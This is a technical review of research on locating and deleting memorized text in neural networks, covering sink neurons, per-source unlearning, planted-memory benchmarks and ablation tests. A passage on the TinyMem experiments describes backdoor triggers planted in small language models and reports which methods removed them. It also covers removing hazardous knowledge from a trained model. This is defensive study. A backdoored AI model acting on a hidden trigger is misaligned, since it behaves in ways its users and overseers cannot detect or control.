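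After ten cycles, the sinks contribute 7.7 points and the shared neurons 2.2. Ghosal and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a simplified network. The bounds guarantee that most of the memory collects in the sinks only if each sink is active on a small enough share of the other sequences.

The real separation could be sharper than in this example. Once the sinks can supply the memorized continuation, the loss on the story is low at the next repetition. The gradient is then small, so the shared neurons store little more of the story, and training on other text erodes what they have already stored. Random activation also limits co-adaptation, because the shared neurons never train with one fixed set of sinks they could come to depend on.

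Two observations support this account. When one story was repeated every 40 steps, the loss on it still swung widely late in ordinary training but stayed lower and steadier with MemSinks. In the main experiment, the loss on the repeated stories with the sinks off began to rise again late in training, which suggests that the shared neurons memorized some of the text early and later lost it.

However, the mechanism works only if other text interferes with the memory. In the simplified network that Ghosal and colleagues analyze, a training step on another sequence erodes the memory more if that sequence produces activations similar to those of the memorized one. The shared neurons might therefore keep a memorized sequence that resembles little else in the training data. The experiments did not test this, because the repeated texts were all ordinary children's stories.

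#### Results

On the children's stories, the model with its sinks turned off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. MemSinks also balanced forgetting against damage better than Hard Concrete and integrated gradients did on ordinary models. The damage was greater in smaller models.

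They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text plus 5,000 children's stories that they repeated. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Training with MemSinks and then turning the sinks off removed at least half of that gap. The MemSinks models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained with the repetitions, and at least as well as models that saw each story only once. They could therefore learn general skills from the repeated text without retaining all of its wording.

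Suppose the loss is 2 per token on new stories and 0.01 on memorized ones. An ordinary model then gives a memorized passage of 50 tokens a probability of e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%. If MemSinks closes half the gap, the loss is about 1 and the probability falls to e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², so the model would practically never produce the passage. But an unseen passage of the same length would have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the model would still retain a clear trace of the memorized one. The average loss can also be high even if the model still reproduces some individual passages, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract them.

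#### Identifying repeated text

MemSinks works only if it can identify copies of the same text. To test how much this matters, Ghosal and colleagues sometimes gave repeated stories a random wrong identifier. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases but confined memorization much less well at 50%. Activating too many sinks for each sequence also weakened it. Of the settings they tried, activating 30% of them worked best, and the method broke down at 70%.

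In the larger models, the identifier was a hash of the document, a number computed from its tokens. Changing a single word normally produces a different hash. If a news report appears on 100 websites with small differences, each version will activate a different set of sinks, and only the shared neurons will be active for every version. The method would then treat the report much like general knowledge. Grouping near-copies under one identifier would avoid this but would require more work before training.

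### One set of neurons for each source

The experiments with MemSinks switched off all the sinks at once, so they did not delete individual texts. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended the method to do this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their models, called NULLs, assign a set of sinks to each source, such as an article or a collection of books. Turning on a source's sinks lets the model use what it learned from that source.

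They trained a 1-billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of the sinks. To delete an article, they left its sinks off and turned on those of the most similar other article. They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and computed a truth ratio, which is the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, adjusted for length. They counted a ratio above 1 as recall of the fact.

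The ratio mostly fell close to zero for facts that appeared only in the deleted article, and hardly changed for facts that also appeared in other articles. The model could still predict some facts from the deleted article, but so could a model trained without that article, presumably from related knowledge. By this test, switching off one article's sinks came close to the leave-one-out standard. Two methods that retrain an ordinary model to forget an article damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts found only in that article.

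Ghosal and colleagues also ran the missing extraction tests for MemSinks, though on a set of books instead of a single article. They trained another 1-billion-weight model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, specially optimized prompts extracted about as much of the text as they did from a model that had never seen the books. Further training on part of the books did not bring back the rest any faster than in that model.

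These are the best results so far for deleting a chosen source, but the experiments only turned the sinks off. The model's weights still contain the information, and since a fixed rule derives each article's sinks from its title, anyone with the weights and the code could turn them on again. Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, setting the weights of the source's sinks to zero, but do not report testing it.

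Permanent deletion would affect other articles because the sinks are shared. Each sink serves 1.25% of the articles, or about 75,000. Deleting one article's 100 sinks would remove only one or two sinks from any other article, which might do little harm. But after 50 such deletions, only about 0.9875⁵⁰ = 53% of the sinks would be left, so the remaining articles would have lost nearly half of their sinks on average. A larger pool of sinks would slow this loss.

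The developer also has to define the sources before training. If the sources are articles, the developer can delete an article from the model but not a single sentence in it. A telephone number that appears in two articles may survive the deletion of either one, because the model stores it as shared information. Ghosal and colleagues did not test models with more than 1 billion weights, and they leave open how to preserve the separation during the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

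### Models that are already trained

Example-tied dropout, gradient masking, MemSinks and NULLs all have to be in place from the start of training, so they can't delete anything from an existing model. Other researchers have tried to add reserved neurons afterwards. The method of Schoepf and colleagues, REM, does this for image classifiers that have learned from bad data:

1. It adds new, untrained neurons to the network.
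2. It trains the original part to forget the bad images that somebody has identified, until it gives their assigned labels less than 20% of the time.
3. It retrains the enlarged network on all the data, in order to repair the damage. Each image activates its own random set of new neurons, except that all the identified bad images share one set. At the same time, the method continues to suppress the bad labels in the original part.
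4. It discards the new neurons.

The third step is meant to route bad data through the shared set, including similar images that nobody has identified. Averaged over three kinds of bad data and different shares of identified images, REM raised the share of bad images classified correctly from 35% to 81%. Test accuracy rose slightly, to 90.5%. However, REM removes bad images as a group, and its second step relies on an existing unlearning method to clear the original neurons.

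Clearing the original neurons is also necessary in language models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge out of a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The method adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous subject and then removes them. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the removal. Masking keeps new information out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already contain. The full method also makes the original experts forget the subject and trains the router to send it to the new ones. It left less hazardous knowledge in the model than any version that omitted one of these steps.

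## Do the methods find the right place when the place is known?

Researchers can also use gradient masking to test search methods. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which neurons hold a memorized example, so researchers can't check the neurons that Hard Concrete or integrated gradients selects against a known answer. With gradient masking, they can train the example into neurons they choose and then see whether a method finds those neurons.

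The output of one search method can't serve as the answer key for another. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls using it that way circular. Suppose integrated gradients selects 100 neurons for a memorized telephone number, and Activations selects 60 of the same neurons. The overlap only measures how far the two methods agree. Both may have selected neurons that are very active on all text and missed the neurons that hold the number.

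The problem can affect whole benchmarks. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue that tests of unlearning should examine a model's weights as well as its answers. They choose which weights to examine by checking which words each feed-forward output vector favors, much as Geva and colleagues found the vector for drinks. A vector that favors words about a subject is probably related to that subject. But a benchmark built this way depends on the technique finding the right vectors, so it can't also test whether the technique finds them.

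Ablation is a more independent check because it changes the network. It can show that the selected neurons matter to recall, but not which neurons the search missed.

### One sentence in chosen neurons

Chang and colleagues built a test with a known answer, which they call the INJ benchmark. They collected 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The four language models in the test had learned from text released before 2021, so they could not have memorized these sentences already. The test has four steps for each sentence:

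1. Take a fresh copy of the model.
2. Choose a random 1% or 0.1% of the output vectors from all feed-forward layers together.
3. Train only these vectors on the sentence until the loss is below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 95% for each correct token.
4. Run a search method on the changed copy and take the k% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer.

Each output vector belongs to one neuron, so the second step gives a list of correct neurons. Chang and colleagues measure the share of them that a search finds:

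recall = (chosen neurons that the search selected) / (all chosen neurons)

Recall here means the share of the known neurons that a search selects, not the model's recall of the sentence. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, 0.1% of the neurons is about 524. A random selection of 0.5% of the neurons, or about 2,620, would include two or three of the 524. Hard Concrete's selection of the same size included about 431, a recall of 82%.

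The table gives the recall for this setting, with 0.1% of the neurons injected and 0.5% selected:

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) | Pythia (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 94.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Zero-Out | 90.9% | 31.9% | 26.6% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8% | 29.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% |
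| Activations | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All five methods did far better than chance, and the two learned masks, Slimming and Hard Concrete, did best. Chang and colleagues compared the masks with integrated gradients in 24 settings, which differed in the model, the share of neurons injected and the share selected. Slimming was significantly better in all 24 and Hard Concrete in 23. The results hardly changed when they doubled the number of sentences or drew different random vectors for the smallest model.

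The order of the other methods is less clear. Chang and colleagues rank Activations last overall, but in the table it beats integrated gradients on three of the four models. When the searches could select only 0.1% of the neurons, Activations did worse than integrated gradients on both GPT-2 models and slightly better on both Pythia models.

#### Wrong neurons among the right ones

Recall does not count wrong selections. If a search selects five times as many neurons as the researchers injected, at least 80% of its selections will be wrong, even if it finds every correct neuron. In the example with 2,620 selected neurons, about 2,190 had nothing to do with the injection. When Hard Concrete could select only as many neurons as the researchers had injected, it found 46% to 56% of the correct ones in the 0.1% setting, so ablating its selection would switch off roughly one unrelated neuron for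 every correct one. With a naturally memorized text, nobody knows how many neurons to select, which adds to the difficulty.

The number of neurons that share a memory also seems to matter. In the smallest model, 0.1% of the neurons is only 37, so each has to supply a substantial part of the sentence, and ablating one should noticeably raise the loss. Zero-Out found 54% of these neurons when it selected the same number. In GPT-2 XL and the smaller Pythia model, 0.1% is just over 300 neurons, and Zero-Out found 14% and 17% of them. When Chang and colleagues injected sentences into 1% of the smallest model's neurons, or 369, Zero-Out found only 25%. The difference between models therefore comes at least partly from the number of neurons involved. If natural memories involve hundreds of neurons, searching one neuron at a time is less likely to find them.

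#### What the answer key leaves out

The list of chosen neurons is also an imperfect answer key. The gradient for an output vector vᵢ is proportional to the neuron's activation aᵢ, so training on a sentence barely changes the vector of a chosen neuron that is almost inactive on it. That neuron still counts as correct, and a search that leaves it out loses recall. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained vectors may not contribute to the memory. This is partly why they injected sentences into only 0.1% of the vectors, where the model is more likely to need all of them. Recall was generally higher than with 1%, even though randomly selecting as many neurons as were trained would have given a tenth of the recall.

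The key can also count relevant neurons as wrong. Suppose a chosen neuron in layer 5 has learned to produce a signal for "Gamma variant", and an unchanged neuron in layer 9 turns that signal into the next word. The model needs both neurons to recall the sentence, but the key contains only the first. The benchmark therefore measures whether a search finds the neurons whose weights stored the new information, which may be only some of the neurons needed to recall it.

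### Personal data in chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted information on a larger scale while the models continued to learn from ordinary text. Their test, LACUNA, uses 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a telephone number and a driver's license number. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask containing a random 5% of the individual weights in most of the model, with no weight in more than one mask.

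They then continued training two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on 7.7 billion tokens. Somewhat more than half of the tokens were ordinary text, which updated all the weights. The rest were descriptions of the invented people and questions and answers about them, which updated only the weights in the group's mask. Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorize the details reliably.

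Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set. An unlearning method should change only the 15% of weights in the forget groups' masks. LACUNA measures where an unlearning method changes the weights and does not directly test search methods such as Hard Concrete. Because it measures this for groups of people, even a perfect score would not show that a method can locate one person's telephone number.

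#### Scoring the changes

The measure is again the AUC, which here is the chance that a random weight inside the forget masks scores higher than a random one outside them. The simplest score is how much unlearning changes the weight. Suppose it changes two weights inside the masks by 5 and 3 units, and three weights outside by 4, 2 and 1. The inside weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs of one inside and one outside weight, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Changes unrelated to the masks give an AUC of 0.5.

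Boglioni and colleagues also tried other scores, such as whether unlearning reversed the change that the planted data had caused. For each method, they report the score that gives the highest AUC. They compared three existing methods:

- SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely and can change any weight.
- AlphaEdit rewrites output matrices in a few early and middle feed-forward layers.
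- MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the model in which the forget set and the retain set differ, and trains only those parts.

A fourth method, OracleGrad, has access to the true masks. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, but changes only weights inside the forget masks. The results for email addresses in the smaller model were as follows:

| Method | AUC | Tokens of forgotten addresses still predicted correctly |
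|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% |

The AUCs were nearly the same for the other details and for the larger model, where SimNPO never exceeded 0.516. OracleGrad's high AUC follows from its design. It probably fell short of 1 because some weights inside the masks did not change.

Changing the right weights may matter little for suppressing an answer. In the smaller model, SimNPO reduced the share of correctly predicted tokens to 1.7% for telephone numbers and 0.9% for license numbers, even though it spread its changes almost evenly over the right and wrong weights. However, it did more damage to general ability, lowering the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

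The random masks make the test unusually hard for methods that select whole parts of a model. If a neuron's output vector has 2,000 weights, about 100 of them belong to each of the six masks. Larger parts are divided just as evenly, so no neuron or layer belongs to one group more than another, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex could not gain anything from which ones they selected. They could score above 0.5 only by changing the right weights inside those parts. Boglioni and colleagues checked this separately and found no improvement. These methods might do better if a memory were concentrated in particular neurons.

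#### Relearning

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten details would come back. They briefly trained each model to answer questions about other people from the planted data, in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They prompted each model 200 times and counted the people, out of the 100 in the forget set, about whom it revealed a detail at least once.

Many email addresses came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the right weights makes unlearning more durable. But for telephone and license numbers, SimNPO was just as resistant as OracleGrad, even though its AUC was again close to 0.5. The larger model also revealed no telephone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex.

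OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in which weights it changes, and no run applied this objective to an equally large set of wrong weights. Some of its resistance to relearning may therefore come from the objective, or from how strongly it initially suppressed the answers.

### Whether successful forgetting shows correct localization

Training can suppress an answer without changing the neurons that supply it. In the earlier example, text A needs 4 points and gets 5 from neurons 1 and 2. Training could leave both neurons unchanged and alter the output vector of neuron 3 so that it subtracts 2 points from A's score. The network would then fail to recall A, but it would be wrong to conclude that neuron 3 had stored A.

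Ablation is more limited than further training because it can only remove what a neuron already contributes. Chang and colleagues therefore use ablation to judge their search methods on naturally memorized text. They argue that ablation can delete a text only if the search has found the right neurons, whereas training with gradients can succeed even if it hasn't.

#### Facts in single layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two directly for facts. They located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The method adds random noise to the name in a prompt, which makes the model lose the answer, and then restores the activations of a few neighboring layers from the undisturbed run. The score for a layer is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

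tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_original − P_noisy)

For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.6, the tracing effect would be (0.6 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.65.

Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer by changing one feed-forward layer at a time. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, which ROME normally edits, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

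One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods or tried to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Across these tests, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The conclusion was the same when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of by tracing.

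They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. On this account, the results do not show that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies where activations carry the answer, while an edit shows where a change can alter it, so success with one is not evidence for the other.

#### The right place against a random one

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the control that LACUNA lacks. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, with 10% of the pairs as the forget set. In their first experiment, three search methods each selected 10% of the feed-forward output vectors, and unlearning changed only those vectors. Changing a random 10% instead gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of the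 three selections.

This could simply mean that the search methods selected the wrong vectors. In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues therefore planted the information themselves:

1. They trained the model on the retain set only.
2. They trained a random 10% of the output vectors on the forget set and froze everything else.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on the vectors that had learned the forget set and once on a different random 10%.

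A model that forgets more usually retains less, so one of their measures is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting over the whole course of unlearning. The area would be 1 if the model forgot everything it should and lost nothing else. With one unlearning method on the 7-billion-weight model, the area was 0.639 for the right vectors and 0.638 for the wrong ones. They made 16 such comparisons, with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. None showed a significant difference, and the lowest p-value was 0.31.

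Unlearning methods usually train on the model's final answers, which may be too indirect for knowing where the data is stored to help. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce the outputs they had before the model was trained on the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

With only five runs per condition, the experiment could miss a small advantage. The regions were also very large. In the 8-billion-weight model, 10% is about 46,000 output vectors, so 188 million weights were available to suppress 400 answers. A region this large can probably compensate for almost anything stored elsewhere, but a region of 40 neurons may not be able to.

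The measures also depended only on the model's output. When unlearning changed the wrong region, the vectors that stored the forget set did not change, so the planted information was still in the weights. Lee and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore it more easily than after unlearning in the right region, so their result is compatible with the claim by Boglioni and colleagues that unlearning in the right place makes forgetting more durable. Testing that claim would require applying the same unlearning method to the right weights and to the wrong ones, then running the relearning test on both resulting models.

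*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compared located and random parts of language models. When models were trained on a new task, updating 800 located weight matrices worked better than updating all of them, but not clearly better than updating 800 random ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the parts that matter changing during training, which makes a selection made beforehand outdated. The located parts had a small advantage for removing knowledge of biology. The model answered 73.6% of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6% for random parts, and scored slightly higher on a test of other knowledge.

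#### Gains in image classifiers

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues found a much larger advantage for located weights in image classifiers. Their algorithm, Deletion by Example Localization, builds on the greedy search by Maini and colleagues but selects all the channels at once:

1. It scores each weight by |weight × gradient|, with the gradient taken on the forget set.
2. It scores each channel by the average of its highest-scoring weights.
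3. It selects the channels with the highest scores until they contain a fixed share of the network's weights, such as 30%.
4. It resets these weights to random values and retrains them on the retain set.

After an attempt to remove 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the network's accuracy on those images was within one percentage point of the target, the accuracy of a network trained from scratch without them. With the best earlier method that changes only selected weights, the gap was 3 to 4 points. A control used random channels, with the same number taken from each layer. With 16% of the weights selected, the gap was 2.9 points for the located channels and 8.6 for the random ones. Test accuracy was slightly better with the random channels.

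Selecting the channels with the original greedy search worked less well, leaving the network 13.3 points too accurate on the forget set, compared with 18.6 for a matching random selection. Resetting the selected channels did not make the network behave as if it had never seen the images, even though removing a few channels may be enough to flip an image's label.

The new algorithm can succeed even when the selected channels are not specific to the forget set. When the forget set was a random sample from all classes, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also selected channels using gradients from the whole training set. With these channels, the algorithm missed its target by 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for channels selected using the forget set. Much of the benefit may therefore come from resetting channels that are important in general. The choice between the two selections mattered more when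 the forget set came from only two classes.

In the published version of their paper, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compare their method with several alternatives and claim a better trade-off between unlearning and accuracy. However, on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, some methods that change all the weights preserved test accuracy better.

The disagreement with Lee and colleagues may arise partly because the algorithm resets weights. Resetting a weight destroys whatever it stored, so the choice of weights determines what the network loses. Lee and colleagues used methods that train against the unwanted answers and can suppress them from almost anywhere in the network. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the selected channels also worked best with two unlearning methods that don't reset weights. The experiments also differ in the kind of network, the data and the standard for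 success.

### Planted and naturally learned memories

The main objection to INJ, LACUNA and the experiment by Lee and colleagues is that a network might not store planted information the way it stores information it learns naturally. In ordinary training, gradients can change every weight, though they change some much more than others. If the second view is right, gradients strengthen features that already help to predict the text. In the planted tests, only a randomly chosen set of weights can learn the information, even if others would be more suitable.

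INJ is the furthest from ordinary training. The model learns one sentence at a time, while nearly all its weights stay fixed and no other text interferes. This could make the search easier than for a natural memory, because a small number of vectors must store the whole sentence. Recall was lower in models where the sentence was spread over more neurons, which is some evidence for this. But drawing those vectors at random could also make the search harder, because natural training makes the largest changes to weights with large gradients, and gradient-based searches may be best at finding those weights.

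LACUNA is closer to ordinary training because its models learn the planted data alongside billions of tokens of other text. But both models memorized fewer details than when the same data could update all the weights, so the masks constrain how the models learn. Lee and colleagues chose a region of 10% because training only that region fit the forget set about as well as training the whole model, but they acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained without such limits.

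Learned masks ranked first both on INJ and when Chang and colleagues ablated neurons to erase naturally memorized text, which is the best evidence that INJ is relevant to natural memories. The two rankings match less closely for the other methods. In the largest Pythia model, Activations found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did in the setting shown in the table, but ablating the neurons selected by integrated gradients weakened natural memories more.

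## Does removing the neurons spare other memorized text and general ability?

INJ tests whether a search method finds neurons that researchers chose, but not what else those neurons do. Chang and colleagues built a second test, the DEL benchmark, for text that a model memorized in ordinary training. It ablates the neurons that a method selects for one sequence, then measures the effect on that sequence, on the other memorized sequences in the collection and on ordinary text. Comparing the target sequence with the other memorized sequences directly measures how specific the ablation is.

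### How DEL selects and scores memorized text

The training data of the Pythia models is public. Chang and colleagues drew 102,400 sequences from it at random and used the first 32 tokens of each as the opening. They kept a sequence if its next 48 tokens, the continuation, met four conditions:

- The model predicts at least 90% of the tokens correctly when it gets the true earlier tokens each time.
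- When the model generates the whole continuation by itself, the result is within 20 character edits of the true text.
- The continuation has at least 16 different tokens, which excludes repetitive text.
- The sequence is not a near-copy of another one in the collection.

Between 500 and 1,000 sequences passed for each of the two models, which have 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Chang and colleagues sampled 505 of these sequences for each model, using five for tuning and the other 500 for the test.

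OpenAI has not released GPT-2 XL's training data, and Chang and colleagues found fewer than ten memorized sequences when they applied the same procedure to public collections of text. They therefore searched by hand for texts the model was likely to have memorized and collected 105, including quotations, poems, software licenses, contact details and lists such as the signs of the zodiac. They set the lengths of the openings and continuations by trial and error. Many of these texts probably have low leave-one-out scores, like the software license discussed earlier.

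DEL measures recall in two ways. Accuracy is the share of continuation tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding tokens. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the predicted text into the true text. A single token can contain several digits, so edit distance distinguishes a telephone number with one wrong digit from one with three.

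To test general ability, Chang and colleagues measured perplexity on 2,048 random sequences. Perplexity is *e* raised to the mean loss per token, and a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

### Selectivity depends on how much is removed

Chang and colleagues ablated the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest. In the larger Pythia model, that is about 510 or 2,540 neurons per sequence. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the target sequence and, on average, on the other memorized sequences. The ratio is the first loss divided by the second.

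| Method | Target, 0.1% | Others, 0.1% | Ratio | Target, 0.5% | Others, 0.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 26.8 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Ablating random neurons had almost no effect, so the loss of memorized text depends on which neurons are removed. All four methods found neurons that affect the target several times more than they affect an average other sequence, but none found neurons that affect only the target.

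Hard Concrete erased the most. Turning off 0.5% of the neurons to delete one short passage lowered accuracy on that passage from nearly 100% to about 42% and increased the edit distance by 110 characters, in continuations that average 167. It also lowered accuracy on the other memorized sequences by 14.7 points, or about seven of 48 tokens. A sequence that lost that many tokens would no longer be recalled word for word. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 10%, from 5.24 to 5.76.

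A ratio of 3.9 means that, if the damage from separate deletions added up, four deletions would reduce average accuracy on the remaining sequences about as much as one deletion reduces accuracy on its target. Because the test includes 499 other sequences, their combined accuracy loss from a single deletion is about 127 times the target's.

Removing five times as many neurons with Hard Concrete roughly doubled the drop in recall of the target text but nearly quadrupled the drop for other memorized texts. The neurons it ranks lower may be less specific to the target. Recall of the target also has less room to fall further, because even a model that had never seen the text would predict some of its tokens. Either way, a method's measured specificity depends on how many neurons are removed.

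Chang and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients preserves other text best and that the two learned masks are better at erasing the target. But integrated gradients also erases less of the target, so it is fairer to compare settings that erase about the same amount. The target loses about 30 points with either Hard Concrete at 0.1% or integrated gradients at 0.5%. At these settings, other text in the larger Pythia model loses 3.8 points with Hard Concrete and 4.9 with integrated gradients, so the apparent advantage of integrated gradients disappears. In the smaller Pythia model, other text loses 3.7 points with Hard Concrete and 2.1 with integrated gradients, so integrated gradients is more specific there.

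The results also depend on the model and its texts. In GPT-2 XL, removing the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered the target's score by 57.1 points and the scores of other memorized texts by only 4.8, a ratio of about 12. The hand-picked collection for that model is more varied, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which texts disappear together

An average loss can hide large losses on a few sequences. Chang and colleagues therefore measured how deleting each text from GPT-2 XL affected every other one. Ablating the neurons for one mailing address also substantially lowered accuracy on other addresses. Deleting poems, passages from Shakespeare or Bible verses likewise affected the other texts in that group. The methods also selected some of the same neurons for the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

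Chang and colleagues say that Hard Concrete may fail to isolate the neurons for one address, or the model may use the same neurons for several addresses. They also found web pages that contain famous quotations from different books and poems, so GPT-2 XL may have learned some of these quotations together.

The other search methods produced similar groups, so the pattern is not specific to Hard Concrete. But none of the methods accounts for the effect on other text, so a neuron that helps with every address will score highly in all of them, even if each address also has neurons of its own. A search that penalized harm to the other addresses could help decide between the readings. If it still found no way to erase one address and keep the rest, shared neurons would be the better explanation.

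Whether the shared losses matter depends on the purpose of the deletion. Someone removing private addresses may not mind losing several at once, but deleting one poem at a publisher's request should not also remove Bible verses the model has memorized. Chang and colleagues call it debatable whether related texts should count as controls.

In Chang and colleagues' comparison of one layer with many, ablating neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 XL badly damaged the other memorized texts as well as the target. They suggest that the lowest layers process basic information needed for all text. DEL therefore leaves out the bottommost layer, which probably makes every method look more specific than it would if it could select neurons from the whole network. The layer comparison covers only Zero-Out, integrated gradients and Activations, because the learned masks would need separate training for each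 layer.

### Deleting a whole set with a penalty for damage

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, added a penalty for harming performance on ordinary text, but not on other memorized text. They compared 17 ways of reducing memorization. To make this feasible, they built TinyMem, a set of transformers with 2 to 16 layers and fewer than 10 million weights. Some continue number sequences, such as one that multiplies by 7 at each step, and others learn from Wikipedia.

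The training data included two kinds of planted, unwanted content, noise and backdoors. In the noise sequences, randomly chosen tokens differ by one from their correct values, so a model given the clean opening can produce the altered continuation only if it has memorized that continuation. A backdoor is a trigger after which the sequence repeats a single token. Like the marked images that defeated example-tied dropout, it is closer to a rule than to a memorized example.

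Eleven of the 17 methods ablate parts of a trained model. Five are the neuron methods from Chang and colleagues. The other six remove individual weights, and one of these is the greedy search of Maini and colleagues. The most successful is a new method, BalancedSubnet, which gives every weight a score and repeats three steps:

1. Set a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores, to zero.
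2. Run the model on memorized sequences and on other, random sequences.
3. Adjust the scores, but not the weights themselves, to lower the objective −(1 − w) · L(memorized) + w · L(other).

L is the loss, and w sets the importance of the other text. Removing a weight is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the method computes the gradient as if removal were smooth.

Suppose removing one group of weights raises the loss on memorized text to 4 and the loss on other text to 3.1, while removing a second group raises them to 5 and 4.5. With w = 0.5, the objective is −2 + 1.55 = −0.45 for the first group and −2.5 + 2.25 = −0.25 for the second. BalancedSubnet selects the first group because its objective is lower, even though removing the second would erase more of the memorization. Subnet, a simpler version without the penalty, would select the second.

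Unlike Slimming and Hard Concrete, which look for neurons sufficient for recall, BalancedSubnet looks directly for weights whose removal stops it.

#### Results in small and large models

A four-layer model trained on multiplication reproduced 34.7% of the noisy sequences and continued new sequences with 97.0% accuracy. BalancedSubnet lowered reproduction to 0.06% and accuracy only to 96.1%. After Hard Concrete, the model still reproduced 9.1% of the noisy sequences, and its accuracy was 94.7%. The Activations method stopped it from reproducing any of them, but accuracy fell to 87.4%. In a four-layer language model with a backdoor, all five neuron methods left the backdoor fully intact. BalancedSubnet removed it but raised perplexity from 63 to 72.

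Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried example-tied dropout, which had worked well in image classifiers. It removed the noise from the multiplication model, but accuracy on new sequences fell to 41.6%, and the language models could no longer predict ordinary text. A model trained with neurons reserved for single items may therefore not be usable once those neurons are turned off, though the later MemSinks models did predict new stories well.

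The tests on Pythia used the sequences from DEL but counted only those that the model continued exactly for 40 tokens. The table shows the results for the 6.9-billion-weight model. The perplexities start higher than in DEL, so only the relative changes are comparable.

| Method | Removes | Penalizes harm to other text | Sequences still reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.3% | 19.5 |
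| Slimming | neurons | no | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | no | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Activations | neurons | no | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Subnet | weights | no | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| Greedy search | weights | yes | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | yes | 6.5% | 22.7 |

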